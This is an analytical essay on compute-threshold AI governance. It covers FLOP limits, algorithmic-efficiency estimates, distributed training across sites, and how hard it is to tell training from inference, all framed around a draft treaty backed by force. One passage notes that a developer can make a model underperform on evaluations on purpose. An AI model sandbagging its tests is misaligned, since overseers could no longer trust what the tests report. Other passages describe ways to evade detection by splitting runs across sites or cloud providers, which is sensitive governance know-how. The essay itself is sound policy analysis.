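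Training compute is linked to risk only indirectly, through a model's error and then its capabilities, and each link is loose. Heim and Koessler therefore want to use the threshold only to select models for closer examination. They think tests of the model should then largely determine what its developer has to do, and that the developer should be able to drop any early precautions that prove unnecessary.

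They also offer a general rule: the cruder the measure, the milder and easier to reverse its consequences should be, and the stricter the consequences, the higher the threshold should be. The draft treaty fits this rule poorly. Few consequences are as severe or as hard to reverse as bombing a data centre, yet the treaty's ceiling is well below both legal thresholds. Heim and Koessler described a threshold between 10^24 and 10^25 as very cautious for 2024 and the most likely to catch harmless models. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that compute thresholds should not be a direct input to high-stakes decisions.

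MIRI argues against waiting for tests because a finished superintelligence may be impossible to contain. This is also an objection to Heim and Koessler's rule that compute should serve only as a first filter, since a first filter is useful only if there is time for a second. Anyone who accepts MIRI's argument can reject the rule for superintelligence and still accept it for other dangers.

Heim and Koessler's reasoning suggests that a treaty could use a FLOP threshold differently, by giving other states a right to inspect when a training run crosses it. Any decision about force could then depend on what the inspectors found. This would not work against a country that keeps inspectors out.

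### Hooker's objections

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, doubts that a compute threshold is even a good filter. None of the policies that use 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP includes a reason for using that figure over a higher or lower one. Small models also keep overtaking large ones. Aya 23, with 8 billion weights, easily outperforms BLOOM, which has 176 billion, and Hooker found a growing number of large models on a public leaderboard that scored below the best small ones. She attributes this largely to better data, better training techniques and extra computation when the model is in use, which a count of training FLOP largely misses.

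Hooker's examples are a little weaker than they look because they compare numbers of weights. FLOP also depends on the amount of training text, so a small model trained on a great deal of text can use as much computation as a big one. But the examples do show that developers were getting more out of models of a given size. Heim and Koessler accept that thresholds will need updating, but they object that Hooker overlooks what the laws use the thresholds for.

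Hooker thinks fixed limits suit stable quantities such as birth weight. For AI, she proposes a moving threshold, under which auditors would examine the top 5 to 10% of models on an index of several measures. The EU already uses a relative threshold for the risk of poverty, set at 60% of median income. A moving threshold seems sensible for audits, since auditors would have a steady number of models to examine each year.

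A relative limit, such as the top tenth of models by training compute, would be unworkable as a trigger for force. Some models would exceed it every year, however modest all of them were, so a country could not guarantee its compliance through restraint alone. Its government also couldn't be sure whether its own models were over the limit without knowing about everyone else's.

Later writers have mostly added to the worry that thresholds will go out of date. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that a developer could make a model below the threshold as powerful as models above it by giving it more computation during use, though a model at the level of GPT-4 might not make good use of 100,000 times as much. A threshold that counted computation during use would depend on how people use each model, which is much harder to regulate. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*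 (2026) adds distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, and fine-tuning, which typically takes less than 1% of the original computation.

The newest model doesn't always have the biggest training run. OpenAI used less training computation for GPT-5 than for its predecessor, GPT-4.5. A 2025 analysis listed in *AI software progress*, an index of work by the research group Epoch AI, attributes this to OpenAI's focus on post-training a smaller model.

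### How many models are over the lines

In July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of no model officially reported to have used more than 10^26 operations in training. One model available in the EU, Inflection-2, had an official figure above 10^25, and outside estimates put GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and a few others above 10^25 as well. MIRI counted about 30 models above 10^25 for 2025. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts 165 by the end of 2028, 81 of them above 10^26, with more models added each year than the year before. Any such count is approximate because developers often don't disclose how much computation they used.

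Reviewing 165 models would be a lot of work for a regulator. If a few states announced, without a treaty, that they would attack any training run above 10^25 FLOP, they would soon have either more targets than they could strike or a threat that everyone could see they didn't mean. A treaty would reduce the number of targets by stopping most of those runs. Without one, the threshold for using force has to be one that hardly anyone is about to cross, and neither legal threshold meets that test.

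### How researchers estimate algorithmic efficiency

The count is rising largely because developers are spending more. A fixed threshold also loses its meaning as more efficient algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computation. DeepSeek's V3 was the best open model of its time, yet its training used about a tenth of the computation used for Llama 3, the next best, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*.

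To find an average rate, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, analysed about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023. They started from a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's error to its size:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the error in predicting the next word, N is the number of weights, D is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants. The error falls as N or D grows. Ho and colleagues assumed that each year has the same effect as multiplying N and D by fixed factors, so in the formula a 2022 model counts as having more weights and more text than a 2016 model with the same N and D. They looked for the factors that best fitted the recorded errors. Since computation is roughly 6 × N × D, multiplying the two factors gives the equivalent yearly gain in computation.

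By this method, the computation needed to reach a given error halves about every eight months. That is a 2.8-fold fall each year, which people usually round to three. The 90% interval is wide, running from 2 to 22 months, which corresponds to a yearly fall of between 64-fold and 1.5-fold. An earlier version of *Algorithmic progress in language models* gave a range of 5 to 14 months.

Progress also comes in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the 2017 design behind most current language models, reduced the compute needed for training by a factor of 9.6 (90% interval about 4 to 35), equal to nearly two years of average progress. If someone published a similar advance, developers could soon use 10^24 FLOP to train a model that had previously required almost 10^25. A 10^24 limit that was safe when governments signed the treaty might therefore be unsafe a few months later.

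The central rate, compounded over nine years, gives a gain of about 22,000-fold. The paper advises caution about this figure because no model in the data shows a saving that large, and it finds no compelling evidence that very small models can match much larger ones.

### Newer estimates and the dispute about scale

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by Aaron Scher (2025), a co-author of the draft treaty, gives a much higher figure, based on models released between 2023 and 2025. For each of a series of scores on an index of ten benchmarks, Scher found the model that had reached it with the least computation so far and measured how quickly that minimum fell. The median decrease was 16-fold a year, and an average using his own weights was nearly 60-fold. Overall, he expected a decrease of about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% interval of 2- to 200-fold,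 according to MIRI's summary.

A critic in the comments called the method unreliable because the rates for individual scores ranged from about twofold to almost 30,000-fold. The critic also said that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, had inflated the result. Scher removed them and still got a median of 16, and the critic withdrew that point. One remaining concern is that developers increasingly tune models to do well on benchmarks. The critic's own forecast was not far from Scher's median. It implied that the computation needed to match one DeepSeek model would fall thirteenfold in a year.

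Anson Ho, a lead author of the 2024 study, has also raised his estimate. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, February 2026), he guessed that training efficiency improves tenfold a year once post-training is included, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. He calls the evidence shoddy and says his guess might change from day to day. Tenfold a year would mean a millionfold gain over the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, and he doubts that changes in model design could explain so much. Better training data probably explains a good part of it. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) used small experiments to compare improvements in data and in model design between 2019 and 2025. One reading of their result is that data engineering accounts for most of the progress, though they call that reading naive.

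The other explanation is that the gains depend on scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with and without the main innovations of the past decade. At small scales, they could account for a total gain of less than 100-fold, far short of 22,000-fold. But the transformer's advantage over the older LSTM design grew as they added computation. They extended that trend to the training runs of 2023 and estimated a gain of 3,360-fold since 2012, or about 2.1-fold a year, most of which depended on scale. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, a later analysis by Gundlach, finds a gain of only about 1.6-fold a year when data and model size are fixed.

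If this is right, a cap on computation would also slow the algorithmic progress that erodes it, because developers confined to small runs would gain less from new methods and might not discover the best ones. Gundlach and colleagues think algorithms may have improved only 20-fold in a decade at 10^16 FLOP, which is less than chips did. But the treaty's ceiling is 10^24 FLOP, a hundred million times higher. Epoch AI objects that the study extrapolates from tiny experiments across about five orders of magnitude, and even then it stops short of 10^24. The scale argument is therefore more reassuring about very small clusters than about runs just below the ceiling.

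### Falling prices

People often confuse the falling price of AI with gains in training efficiency. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score was dropping five- to tenfold a year. That is the price of running models, and its fall also reflects competition between companies and cheaper hardware. Excluding those two factors, the paper attributed a drop of about threefold a year to better algorithms. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) explains that the match with the 2024 estimate is partly a coincidence, because the 2024 figure concerns the efficiency of training a model and the 2025 figure concerns the efficiency of running one.

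Cheaper chips let more actors afford to reach a compute threshold, but they do not make a model trained at that threshold more capable. According to Heim and Koessler, the computation that a dollar buys doubles about every 2.1 years. At that pace, the cost of 10^26 operations would fall from $70 million to $7 million in about seven years. The EU AI Act lists "increased hardware efficiency" among the reasons for changing its threshold, which Heim and Koessler suspect is a misunderstanding. The same mistake could be deadly in a treaty backed by force, because a government that cut the limit tenfold after prices fell tenfold would turn harmless runs into violations.

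### How long a fixed limit lasts

If training becomes r times more efficient every year, a capability that takes C FLOP today will take C/r^t FLOP after t years. The requirement will fall a hundredfold in log 100 / log r years. A capability that now needs 10^26 FLOP would need 10^24 after 4.2 years if efficiency improves threefold a year, or after two years if it improves tenfold a year. The last two columns below show how low the draft treaty's limits would have to be after three years to hold capability constant.

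| Gain per year | Estimate from | Years for 10^26 to become 10^24 | Ceiling of 10^24 FLOP | Limit of 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | Gundlach | 9.8 | 2.4 × 10^23 | 3.9 chips |
| 2.1-fold | Gundlach and colleagues | 6.2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 1.7 chips |
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues | 4.2 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 0.6 chips |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI | 2.0 | 10^21 | 0.02 chips |
| 20-fold | MIRI | 1.5 | 1.3 × 10^20 | 0.002 chips |

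The limit on cluster size would become unenforceable first. Even if training efficiency improves only threefold a year, the limit would have to fall below a single H100 after two and a half years, assuming that the chips run for the same length of time. A state cannot enforce a limit of less than one chip, and it certainly can't threaten air strikes against everyone who owns an H100.

These rates come from a period of open competition and fast-growing budgets, and a treaty might slow them a great deal. The relevant rate also depends on the limit's purpose. A limit meant to stop dangerous models from spreading has to keep up with Scher's catch-up rates, which are faster than progress at the frontier, partly because a country copying an existing model can train on its outputs. This technique, called distillation, reduces the computation needed to match an existing model, but as Epoch AI notes,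 it doesn't produce capabilities that no larger model has reached. A country trying to build the first superintelligence would have no such model to copy, so the relevant rate for a limit meant to prevent this is progress at the frontier, which Scher says is harder to measure.

### Three ways to keep a limit up to date

A treaty could lower the limit on a schedule, as Yudkowsky's proposal implies. Everyone would then know years in advance what was forbidden, which is an advantage in a red line. But someone has to choose the rate. If the schedule assumed that training efficiency improves threefold a year and it actually improved tenfold, the limit would be 37 times too high after three years, and dangerous runs might be legal. With the rates reversed, the limit would be 37 times too low. A ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would have fallen to 10^21, which one H100 could reach in twelve days on the treaty's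 own assumptions.

Regulators can tolerate such errors. The EU Act lets the Commission amend its threshold as technology changes, and Heim and Koessler see reasons to raise or lower a threshold. Better algorithms make a training run of a given size more dangerous, which is a reason to lower the threshold, but they also let small companies and academics train capable models, so a lower threshold would burden many more people. Regulators may also learn that models above the threshold are harmless, and raise it.

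If states used military force to enforce a compute limit that fell every year, the owner of a lawful cluster would have to give up chips each year or risk attack. Lowering the limit would keep it closer to the amount of compute needed for dangerous training as training became more efficient, but it would also move the limit towards clusters too small for anyone to find. The limit would become harder to monitor, making both missed violations and false alarms more likely.

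Restricting research into more efficient training would slow the erosion of a compute threshold. If a ban cut the yearly efficiency gain from threefold to a hypothetical 1.3-fold, the compute needed for a given capability would take nearly eighteen years to fall a hundredfold, instead of about four. The draft treaty relies on such restrictions, and MIRI expects monitors to let supervised runs use only algorithms that existed when the agreement began. Gundlach and colleagues' findings offer some support for this approach, since a limit on computation would itself slow the search for better methods.

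The ban on research is weakest when it comes to data. If much of the progress comes from better training text, the ban has to cover people who filter web pages or write practice problems, which looks like ordinary software work. Secret progress would also make the official limit less safe without changing it. The legal thresholds in Europe and California don't stop anyone from finding more efficient methods, so lawmakers there have little experience with restricting such research. An accuser also couldn't point to a FLOP total, which is part of why research fits so badly into the draft treaty's military clause.

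The remaining option is to test new models and lower the limit when they perform better than expected, which the draft treaty would allow its technical body to do. This needs no forecast and would account for better data as well as better algorithms. Heim and Koessler considered a similar measure, "effective compute", which combines training computation with efficiency gains, but advised regulators against using it for now. Researchers disagree about which benchmark to use and when to test, the results come only after training, and a developer can make a model underperform on purpose.

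Testing also takes time. If it took six months to test the models and agree on a new limit, the old limit would by then be about 1.7 times too high if training efficiency improved threefold a year, and 3.2 times too high if it improved tenfold. That hardly matters for a reporting duty, but if the limit were backed by a threat of force, governments outside the agreement would also need notice of each revision, and might suspect that the testers had changed the limit to catch them. The testers would see only the models that members submit. If the scale argument is correct, a new method might look unremarkable in every model small enough to be legal, and the coalition would have no reason to lower the limit until someone used the method in a large secret run.

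## Training spread across many sites

A limit on FLOP covers a whole training run wherever the chips are, but a strike has to hit particular places. This made little difference while developers trained each large model in one data centre. Some now train a single model at several sites, which can be a thousand kilometres apart. This practice, called distributed training, makes it less clear what counts as a "cluster" and which building a government would attack.

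### Why training chips usually sit close together

In ordinary training, thousands of chips work through a batch of text together. Each chip calculates how the weights should change to fit its share of the batch. The chips then combine their results, update the weights and start on the next batch. They exchange updates several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*.

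The amount of data sent in each exchange grows with the number of weights, so a large model needs very fast links. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works out the extreme case of training over home internet connections, which typically upload about 60 megabits a second. At that speed, one exchange for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would take about eight days, and the roughly 235,000 exchanges needed to train it would take some 5,000 years.

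DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, reduces the number of exchanges between sites. Each site gets a complete copy of the model and its own share of the text, trains alone for up to several hundred steps, then sends the change in its weights. The system combines the changes from all the sites, and every site continues from the combined version. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, found that eight groups of chips working this way did as well as chips that synchronised at every step, while communicating 500 times less. Later methods also compress what the sites send.

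The copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, so a distributed run needs more computation to reach the same capability. Epoch AI estimates that using eight sites takes 1.5 times as much computation as using one. Naively extending that trend to 10,000 sites gives a factor of six. A FLOP limit is therefore slightly stricter for a distributed run than for a run at a single site.

The extra cost would hardly deter a government. An earlier MIRI report, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), considers a run that needs 100,000 H100s and splits it across 20 data centres with 5,000 each. Even if the split raised the cost by 30%, a state determined to break an agreement could easily afford it.

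### The largest runs over the internet

Several groups have trained models on chips that independent participants contributed over the internet. The start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 on up to 14 machines at a time, each with eight NVIDIA H100 chips. As of early December 2026, the largest documented run of this kind appears to be Covenant-72B (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, *Covenant-72B*, 2026). Up to 20 participants contributed at any one time, each with at least eight of the newer B200 chips.

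The table compares these models with Llama 2, which Meta trained in the conventional way. The FLOP figures assume six operations per weight per token, a common rule of thumb. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Training site | Weights | Tokens | FLOP | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 32.7% |
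| Consilience | Internet | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 67.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | Data centre | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^23 | 65.6% |

Covenant-72B roughly matched Llama 2 on this test but fell behind it on some others. *ImportAI 449* (2026) describes it as a model that people would have been pleased to use in 2023 or 2024 but that looks a little old-fashioned now. The distance between participants slowed training very little. In each round, they trained for 20 minutes and then spent 70 seconds exchanging updates, over links no faster than 500 megabits a second for downloads and 110 for uploads. These exchanges took up 5.5% of Covenant-72B's training time, compared with about 18% for INTELLECT-1, an earlier and much smaller model.

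Epoch AI estimates that the largest training runs conducted over the internet up to the end of 2025 used about a thousandth as much computation as the largest conventional runs, such as the one for xAI's Grok 4. Internet runs have been growing about 20-fold a year, and the largest conventional runs fivefold. If both trends held, internet runs would catch up in five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that volunteers can assemble enough chips this decade. For comparison, it cites Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulated proteins and could have performed about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days at its peak.

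That is far short of the frontier but twenty times the draft treaty's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. Training Covenant-72B has already taken about half the compute the treaty would allow. With 20 participants, its settings imply about 8 × 10^16 operations a second, so a run on the same network would take nearly five months to reach the ceiling. Anyone who thinks that only frontier-sized runs are dangerous can regard internet training as a problem for the 2030s, but enforcing the treaty's ceiling would mean dealing with it sooner.

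### Companies that link their own data centres

A company with its own fibre-optic cables can keep synchronising its sites at every training step. NVIDIA trained a model with 340 billion weights on about 3,000 chips in two data centres roughly 1,000 kilometres apart, and kept over 96% of the speed measured at a single site. Google has said that it trained Gemini "across multiple sites, and multiple clusters within those sites", according to *multicluster training*, an online reference page.

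Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a much larger system, with data centres beside 23 existing gas power plants in the eastern United States, connected by 4,800 kilometres of fibre. Together the data centres would draw 10 gigawatts and could complete a training run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP, a hundred times the size of Grok 4's, in about 100 days. Communication would add at most five days. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

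Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer single campuses where they can get enough power, because linking sites complicates the engineering and requires permits in several places. Microsoft, though, is already planning a network for training across distant regions. The 23 sites would not be hard to find, since even the smallest would draw 300 megawatts. But a government that wanted to stop such a run by force would be planning to bomb up to 23 places instead of one.

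DeepMind has shown that its own method works between real data centres. Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, reports training a 12-billion-weight model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second (Gbit/s), more than 20 times as fast as with conventional synchronisation. The accompanying paper, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), finds that models of up to 9 billion weights trained this way perform as well as conventionally trained ones. Nobody has published a comparable result for a model the size of today's leading ones.

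### Three tests for a single cluster

Applying the draft treaty's 16-chip limit requires a rule for when separate chips form one cluster. Scher and colleagues count chips together if they meet any one of three tests: the chips are in the same place, the links between separate machines total more than 25 Gbit/s, or the chips are "networked to perform workloads together".

Location is the easiest test for an outsider to apply, at least when the building is large, but it can also group unrelated chips together. One of the draft's examples of a cluster is three servers with eight H100s each in the same building. If three unrelated companies each rented space for one such server in a commercial data centre, their servers would seem to meet that description.

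The threshold was set at 25 Gbit/s because that is faster than internet connections outside data centres, so the rule would not affect ordinary people. It covers the 23-site system, whose links would be 240,000 times as fast. But DeepMind's four regions fell below it, using at most 5 Gbit/s, and Covenant-72B's participants used far less.

Lowering the bandwidth limit wouldn't help much. Covenant-72B's participants needed less than twice the upload speed of a typical home connection, so any limit low enough to cover them would soon cover most of the internet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports growing doubt about networking restrictions, since large training runs can now use a hundredth of the bandwidth.

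The remaining test, joint work, is the only one of the three that describes a distributed run. In INTELLECT-1, each participant had eight H100s, half the limit, and slow links connected the participants, so only the joint-work test would count the 112 chips as a single cluster. On the treaty's assumptions about speed, 112 H100s could reach the 10^24 ceiling in about 104 days.

Satellite images can't show whether sites are working together. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) suggests that monitoring how much data a group of chips sends, and to which addresses, might reveal this. But such monitoring would be difficult unless cloud companies shared information, and according to the paper, developers could probably disguise the pattern. A test based only on joint work would also cover harmless arrangements, such as a chatbot service that shares its work among data centres in several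 countries. An accuser would have to show both that the sites work together and that they are training a model.

How much the definition matters depends on the size limit. If a government announced that it would strike any cluster of 100,000 chips, a developer with 20 sites of 5,000 could claim that each was only a twentieth of the limit. Under the draft treaty, the chips at each of those sites would be enough to make it a covered cluster. Most of Covenant-72B's participants would also be covered, since eight B200s are roughly as fast as 18 H100s. A low limit therefore removes the need to prove that large sites are connected, but that proof would still be needed for groups of very small sites.

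### What intelligence services could find

Scher and colleagues estimate that a single cluster of 100,000 chips would be hard to hide and that a coalition could probably locate one of about 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and think that fewer than 100 would be difficult to find. A developer can make each part of a training run harder to find by splitting the run across sites. For example, 100,000 chips divided evenly among 20 sites would put 5,000 at each, which is between the size a coalition could probably locate and the size Scher and colleagues are unsure about.

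Suppose intelligence services had a 70% chance (an invented figure) of finding each of the 20 sites, independently of the others. They would almost certainly find at least one, and on average they would find 14, but their chance of finding all 20 would be less than one in a thousand. Even at 90% per site, it would be about one in eight. Real discoveries aren't independent, because a purchase record or an informant could expose several sites at once, so the true odds of finding all of them might be better. But it would still be much easier to detect a violation than to locate every site involved.

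Finding a few sites may be enough for an inspection or a round of sanctions, but a strike requires finding more of them. If an attacker destroyed 14 sites at the start of the run and the other six carried on, the run would still have 30,000 of its 100,000 H100s. On the draft's assumptions, those chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in about nine hours instead of under three. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take 39 days instead of 12, a delay of nearly four weeks.

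If a strike destroyed one site, the others could plausibly keep training. DeepMind's system kept training in tests that simulated the loss of whole groups of chips, and it brought the groups back in when they recovered. Its engineers were preparing for hardware failures, which are much less severe than an air raid, but each site also holds a complete copy of the model, so destroying one would destroy neither the weights nor the run. An attack might still stop the project if its owners feared another, so a strike on a distributed run depends more on intimidation than a strike on a single data centre does.

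*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that large training runs could become harder to detect physically within a decade. It also cites a sceptic, Mueller, who regards AI computing as ordinary distributed computing and thinks governing it would require total control over such infrastructure. Mueller's view goes too far for now, because distributed training doesn't increase the supply of chips. Covenant-72B's participants needed server-grade AI chips, so controls on the chip supply would still limit how many anyone could spread across sites.

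### Choosing a target

A state might prefer to attack the computers that combine the updates rather than 20 data centres, but the developer could probably move the combining program to other machines, since it needs so little computing power. In DeepMind's design it runs on ordinary processors, with no AI chips. Covenant-72B's participants passed updates through Cloudflare's commercial storage service and coordinated partly through a blockchain, a shared public ledger. An attack on a commercial storage service would harm many unrelated customers. The draft treaty's military clause could arguably cover such machines, because the treaty defines AI hardware broadly enough to include networking equipment, power supplies and cooling.

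A list of sites can also go out of date during the run. At least 70 participants contributed to Covenant-72B over its lifetime, though never more than 20 at once. DeepMind's researchers tested a run that started with four groups of chips and grew at times to as many as 16, to simulate using spare capacity that varies between day and night. A data centre could be part of such a run when an analyst identifies it but be doing other work when it is struck. Whether that strike counts as a false alarm depends on which of those two moments applies, and neither draft treaty specifies this.

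When the sites are in several countries, choosing which one to strike is also a political decision. CNCF's *Breaking the single datacenter assumption* (2026) describes a demonstration that linked NVIDIA chips in Quebec with AMD chips in Atlanta and managed both from Frankfurt, where there were no AI chips. If a system like this were used for a prohibited training run, an attacker could bomb a site in Canada, the United States or Germany. None of the three countries could end the run alone if the sites elsewhere could continue, and Germany would have none of the run's AI chips to surrender.

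Under the draft treaty, every member must prevent such work on its own territory, so a coalition would normally ask the host government to shut its site down. The coalition might consider force if the host refused or had never joined the treaty. It would then need to decide how large a share of a training run makes a country responsible for the run. The draft's presumption that an illegal run is aimed at superintelligence doesn't resolve that question, because it applies to the development as a whole and sets no minimum contribution.

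Some hosts might not know that they were taking part in a training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a developer who divides a run among several cloud companies so that each part stays below the reporting threshold. Each company would see only a customer renting chips. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 raises a related difficulty, although its participants volunteered. More than 800 machines helped train it by reinforcement learning, most of them by generating answers for a smaller group of machines to learn from. The owner of a machine that generated answers could truthfully say that the machine had only been running a model.

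An unwitting host is a poor target for a strike, because it can usually stop the work once told about it. A cloud company can close an account within minutes, without anyone having to prove what the customer intended. But telling one company could alert the developer, who might move the work elsewhere before the other hosts acted, so governments would want to approach all the hosts at once. They could do that only if they had found every host and the governments concerned were willing to cooperate.

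## Data centres that can both run and train AI models

A government that has located every site in a suspected training run still has to find out what the chips there are doing. A limit on training still lets people run existing models, which they can do in the same data centres used for training. Few AI sites have attracted as much attention from analysts as OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, so it shows how much outsiders can learn.

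### What outsiders know about Abilene

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, a page updated on 1 November 2026, puts the campus's computing capacity at about 1.02 million H100-equivalents. The campus has eight buildings, each with 103 megawatts of computing equipment. Oracle owns the chips, probably NVIDIA B200s and B300s, and OpenAI uses them. Under the draft treaty's assumptions about computing speed, the whole site could reach the 10^24 FLOP ceiling in about 17 minutes, and a single building could do so in just over two hours.

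Epoch AI pieced this together from satellite and drone images, company statements and regulatory filings. The satellite images show cleared land, new roofs and cooling equipment. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, analysts count the cooling units and their fans to estimate how much power the computers inside could use. In March 2026 Buildings 3 and 4 looked finished, but they had fewer cars parked outside than Buildings 1 and 2, so Epoch AI suspected that they were not yet fully running. It had no company statement about Buildings 7 and 8, so it estimated their opening date from the time Building 3 had taken. This means that even the claim that the chips are switched on is an inference for a quarter of the site.

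Heat is more direct evidence. SynMax's *Vulcan Weekly Research* describes thermal drone images that confirmed the first two units were operating. SynMax sells this kind of surveillance and has a reason to praise it. A hot building does show that chips are working, but not what they are working on. Electricity use has the same limitation. Public grid records would also miss part of it, because the campus has its own gas turbines, with an initial capacity of 360 megawatts according to the market research firm Cleanview.

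Public knowledge of the site's use comes from OpenAI. In July 2025 the company reported that Abilene had begun both training and inference, according to *OpenAI and partners are building a massive AI data center in Texas* (2025). In April 2026, after GPT-5.5 was finished, OpenAI disclosed in *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) that it had trained the model there. A government hiding a prohibited training run would not disclose it even afterwards.

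A data centre's size gives some indication of whether it trains models. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, argue that the largest clusters are useful mainly for training, since developers can serve users more efficiently from smaller sites. That reasoning would have correctly suggested that Abilene trained models. But size doesn't show whether a site is training models in a particular week, and a prohibited run might need only a small part of the site. One per cent of Abilene's chips could reach the treaty's ceiling in a little over a day, using about 8 of the site's 824 megawatts, while the other 99% served customers.

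The owner's name can also mislead about who is using a data centre. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* notes that SpaceX rents some of its data centre capacity to Anthropic and Google, so a data centre may be used by its owner's competitors.

### Why training increasingly resembles inference

Reinforcement learning is the main reason that training an AI model also involves running it, because the model has to generate a fresh batch of answers for every update to its weights. After each update, the system copies the new weights to the chips that generate answers, and the next round begins. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, note that developers generate these answers with the same software they use to serve customers.

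Generating answers also usually takes most of the time in each round. Gholipour and colleagues collected earlier measurements of roughly 70%, 85% and over 90%. In their own tests, the share was 49% for ordinary problems and 58% for problems that needed long chains of reasoning. They attribute these lower figures to shorter answers.

Training on a token takes about three times as many FLOP as generating it. If a developer trains once on every answer, generation therefore accounts for only about a quarter of the FLOP, even if it takes 70% of the time. Generation is slow because the chips have to keep loading weights from memory, which *SortedRL* (2026) notes is also the main constraint in ordinary AI services. Someone watching the chips would therefore see mostly inference, even though most of the FLOP went to training.

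A monitor inside the building might notice differences between running a chatbot and training a model by reinforcement learning. A chatbot's weights usually stay the same from one hour to the next, whereas reinforcement learning keeps sending new weights to the chips that generate answers and sending the answers back to the chips that do the training. But the two groups of chips can be in different places, as they were for many of INTELLECT-2's volunteers, and an inspector might visit only one site.

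*Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) takes this much further. It trains a small model to suggest useful concepts to a larger one, whose weights never change. For each problem, the small model proposes eight sets of concepts, and the large model writes 128 answers using each set. A judging model has to assess all 1,024 answers before the small model's weights change. Nearly all the computation goes into running a model that is not being trained.

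Developers can also have one model write practice problems, solutions or other text, then train a different model on it months later. Writing the text is inference by any ordinary definition. *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) examines the answers a model generates during reinforcement learning, which developers usually discard, as a record of what the model learned, separate from its weights. If that record is good enough, a strike that destroyed every copy of the weights could leave the owner with data for rebuilding much of the model's ability.

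The third change is to let a finished model reason for longer or attempt a problem many times, which needs no training. OpenAI's o1 showed that results improve with this extra computation as well as with more training. The draft treaty's FLOP limits don't cover this extra computation, because the weights stay the same. Scher and colleagues list a breakthrough in the use of inference among the innovations that could undermine the agreement with little warning.

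Large training runs account for a minority of spending even within AI companies' research computing budgets. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the final runs for released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024. For two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares over slightly later periods were 22.6% and 12.3%. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. The final runs' shares of FLOP may be higher than their shares of spending, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently. These figures also exclude the cost of serving customers. Still, an observer who checked a research cluster at a random hour would probably not find the kind of run that a compute threshold is meant to catch.

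### Whether generated answers count towards a limit

The draft treaty defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters" and gives reinforcement learning and self-play as examples. Generating answers is a step in reinforcement learning, so the definition is most naturally read as covering it. Whether it covers generating synthetic data is less clear, because the definition doesn't mention synthetic data, and text that another model wrote a year before a training run is not obviously part of that run.

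The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain which computation counts towards the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A developer should include the computation used to generate private synthetic data, even data it discarded, so if it generated 100 samples and trained on the best ten, it counts all 100. It can leave out the computation behind publicly accessible synthetic data, because this data may be impossible to distinguish from other public text. It can also leave out evaluations, exploratory research that only taught its staff something, and the training of a larger model whose outputs it copies through distillation.

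Erben and colleagues recommended a different rule, which counts the computation used to generate data if the data depends on the current state of the model in training, and excludes it if other developers could reuse the data. Their example is AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Generating each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, and training on it took 10^11, so counting only the weight updates would have missed more than 99% of the computation. They would include the games because their value depended on how well the program played at that moment. They would exclude a reusable set of synthetic exam questions, much as they would exclude the work of writing a textbook. They acknowledge that the text of the AI Act weighs against their rule.

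These rules can lead to different conclusions about whether a violation has happened. For example, suppose the limit on further training is 10^23 FLOP for a model with 100 billion weights that existed before the treaty. Its developer generates 500 billion tokens of answers with a model of the same size, which takes 10^23 FLOP, and trains on the best tenth, which takes another 3 × 10^22 FLOP. The total exceeds the limit, although the training alone does not.

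| Rule for counting | Total FLOP | Over the 10^23 limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Weight updates only | 3 × 10^22 | No |
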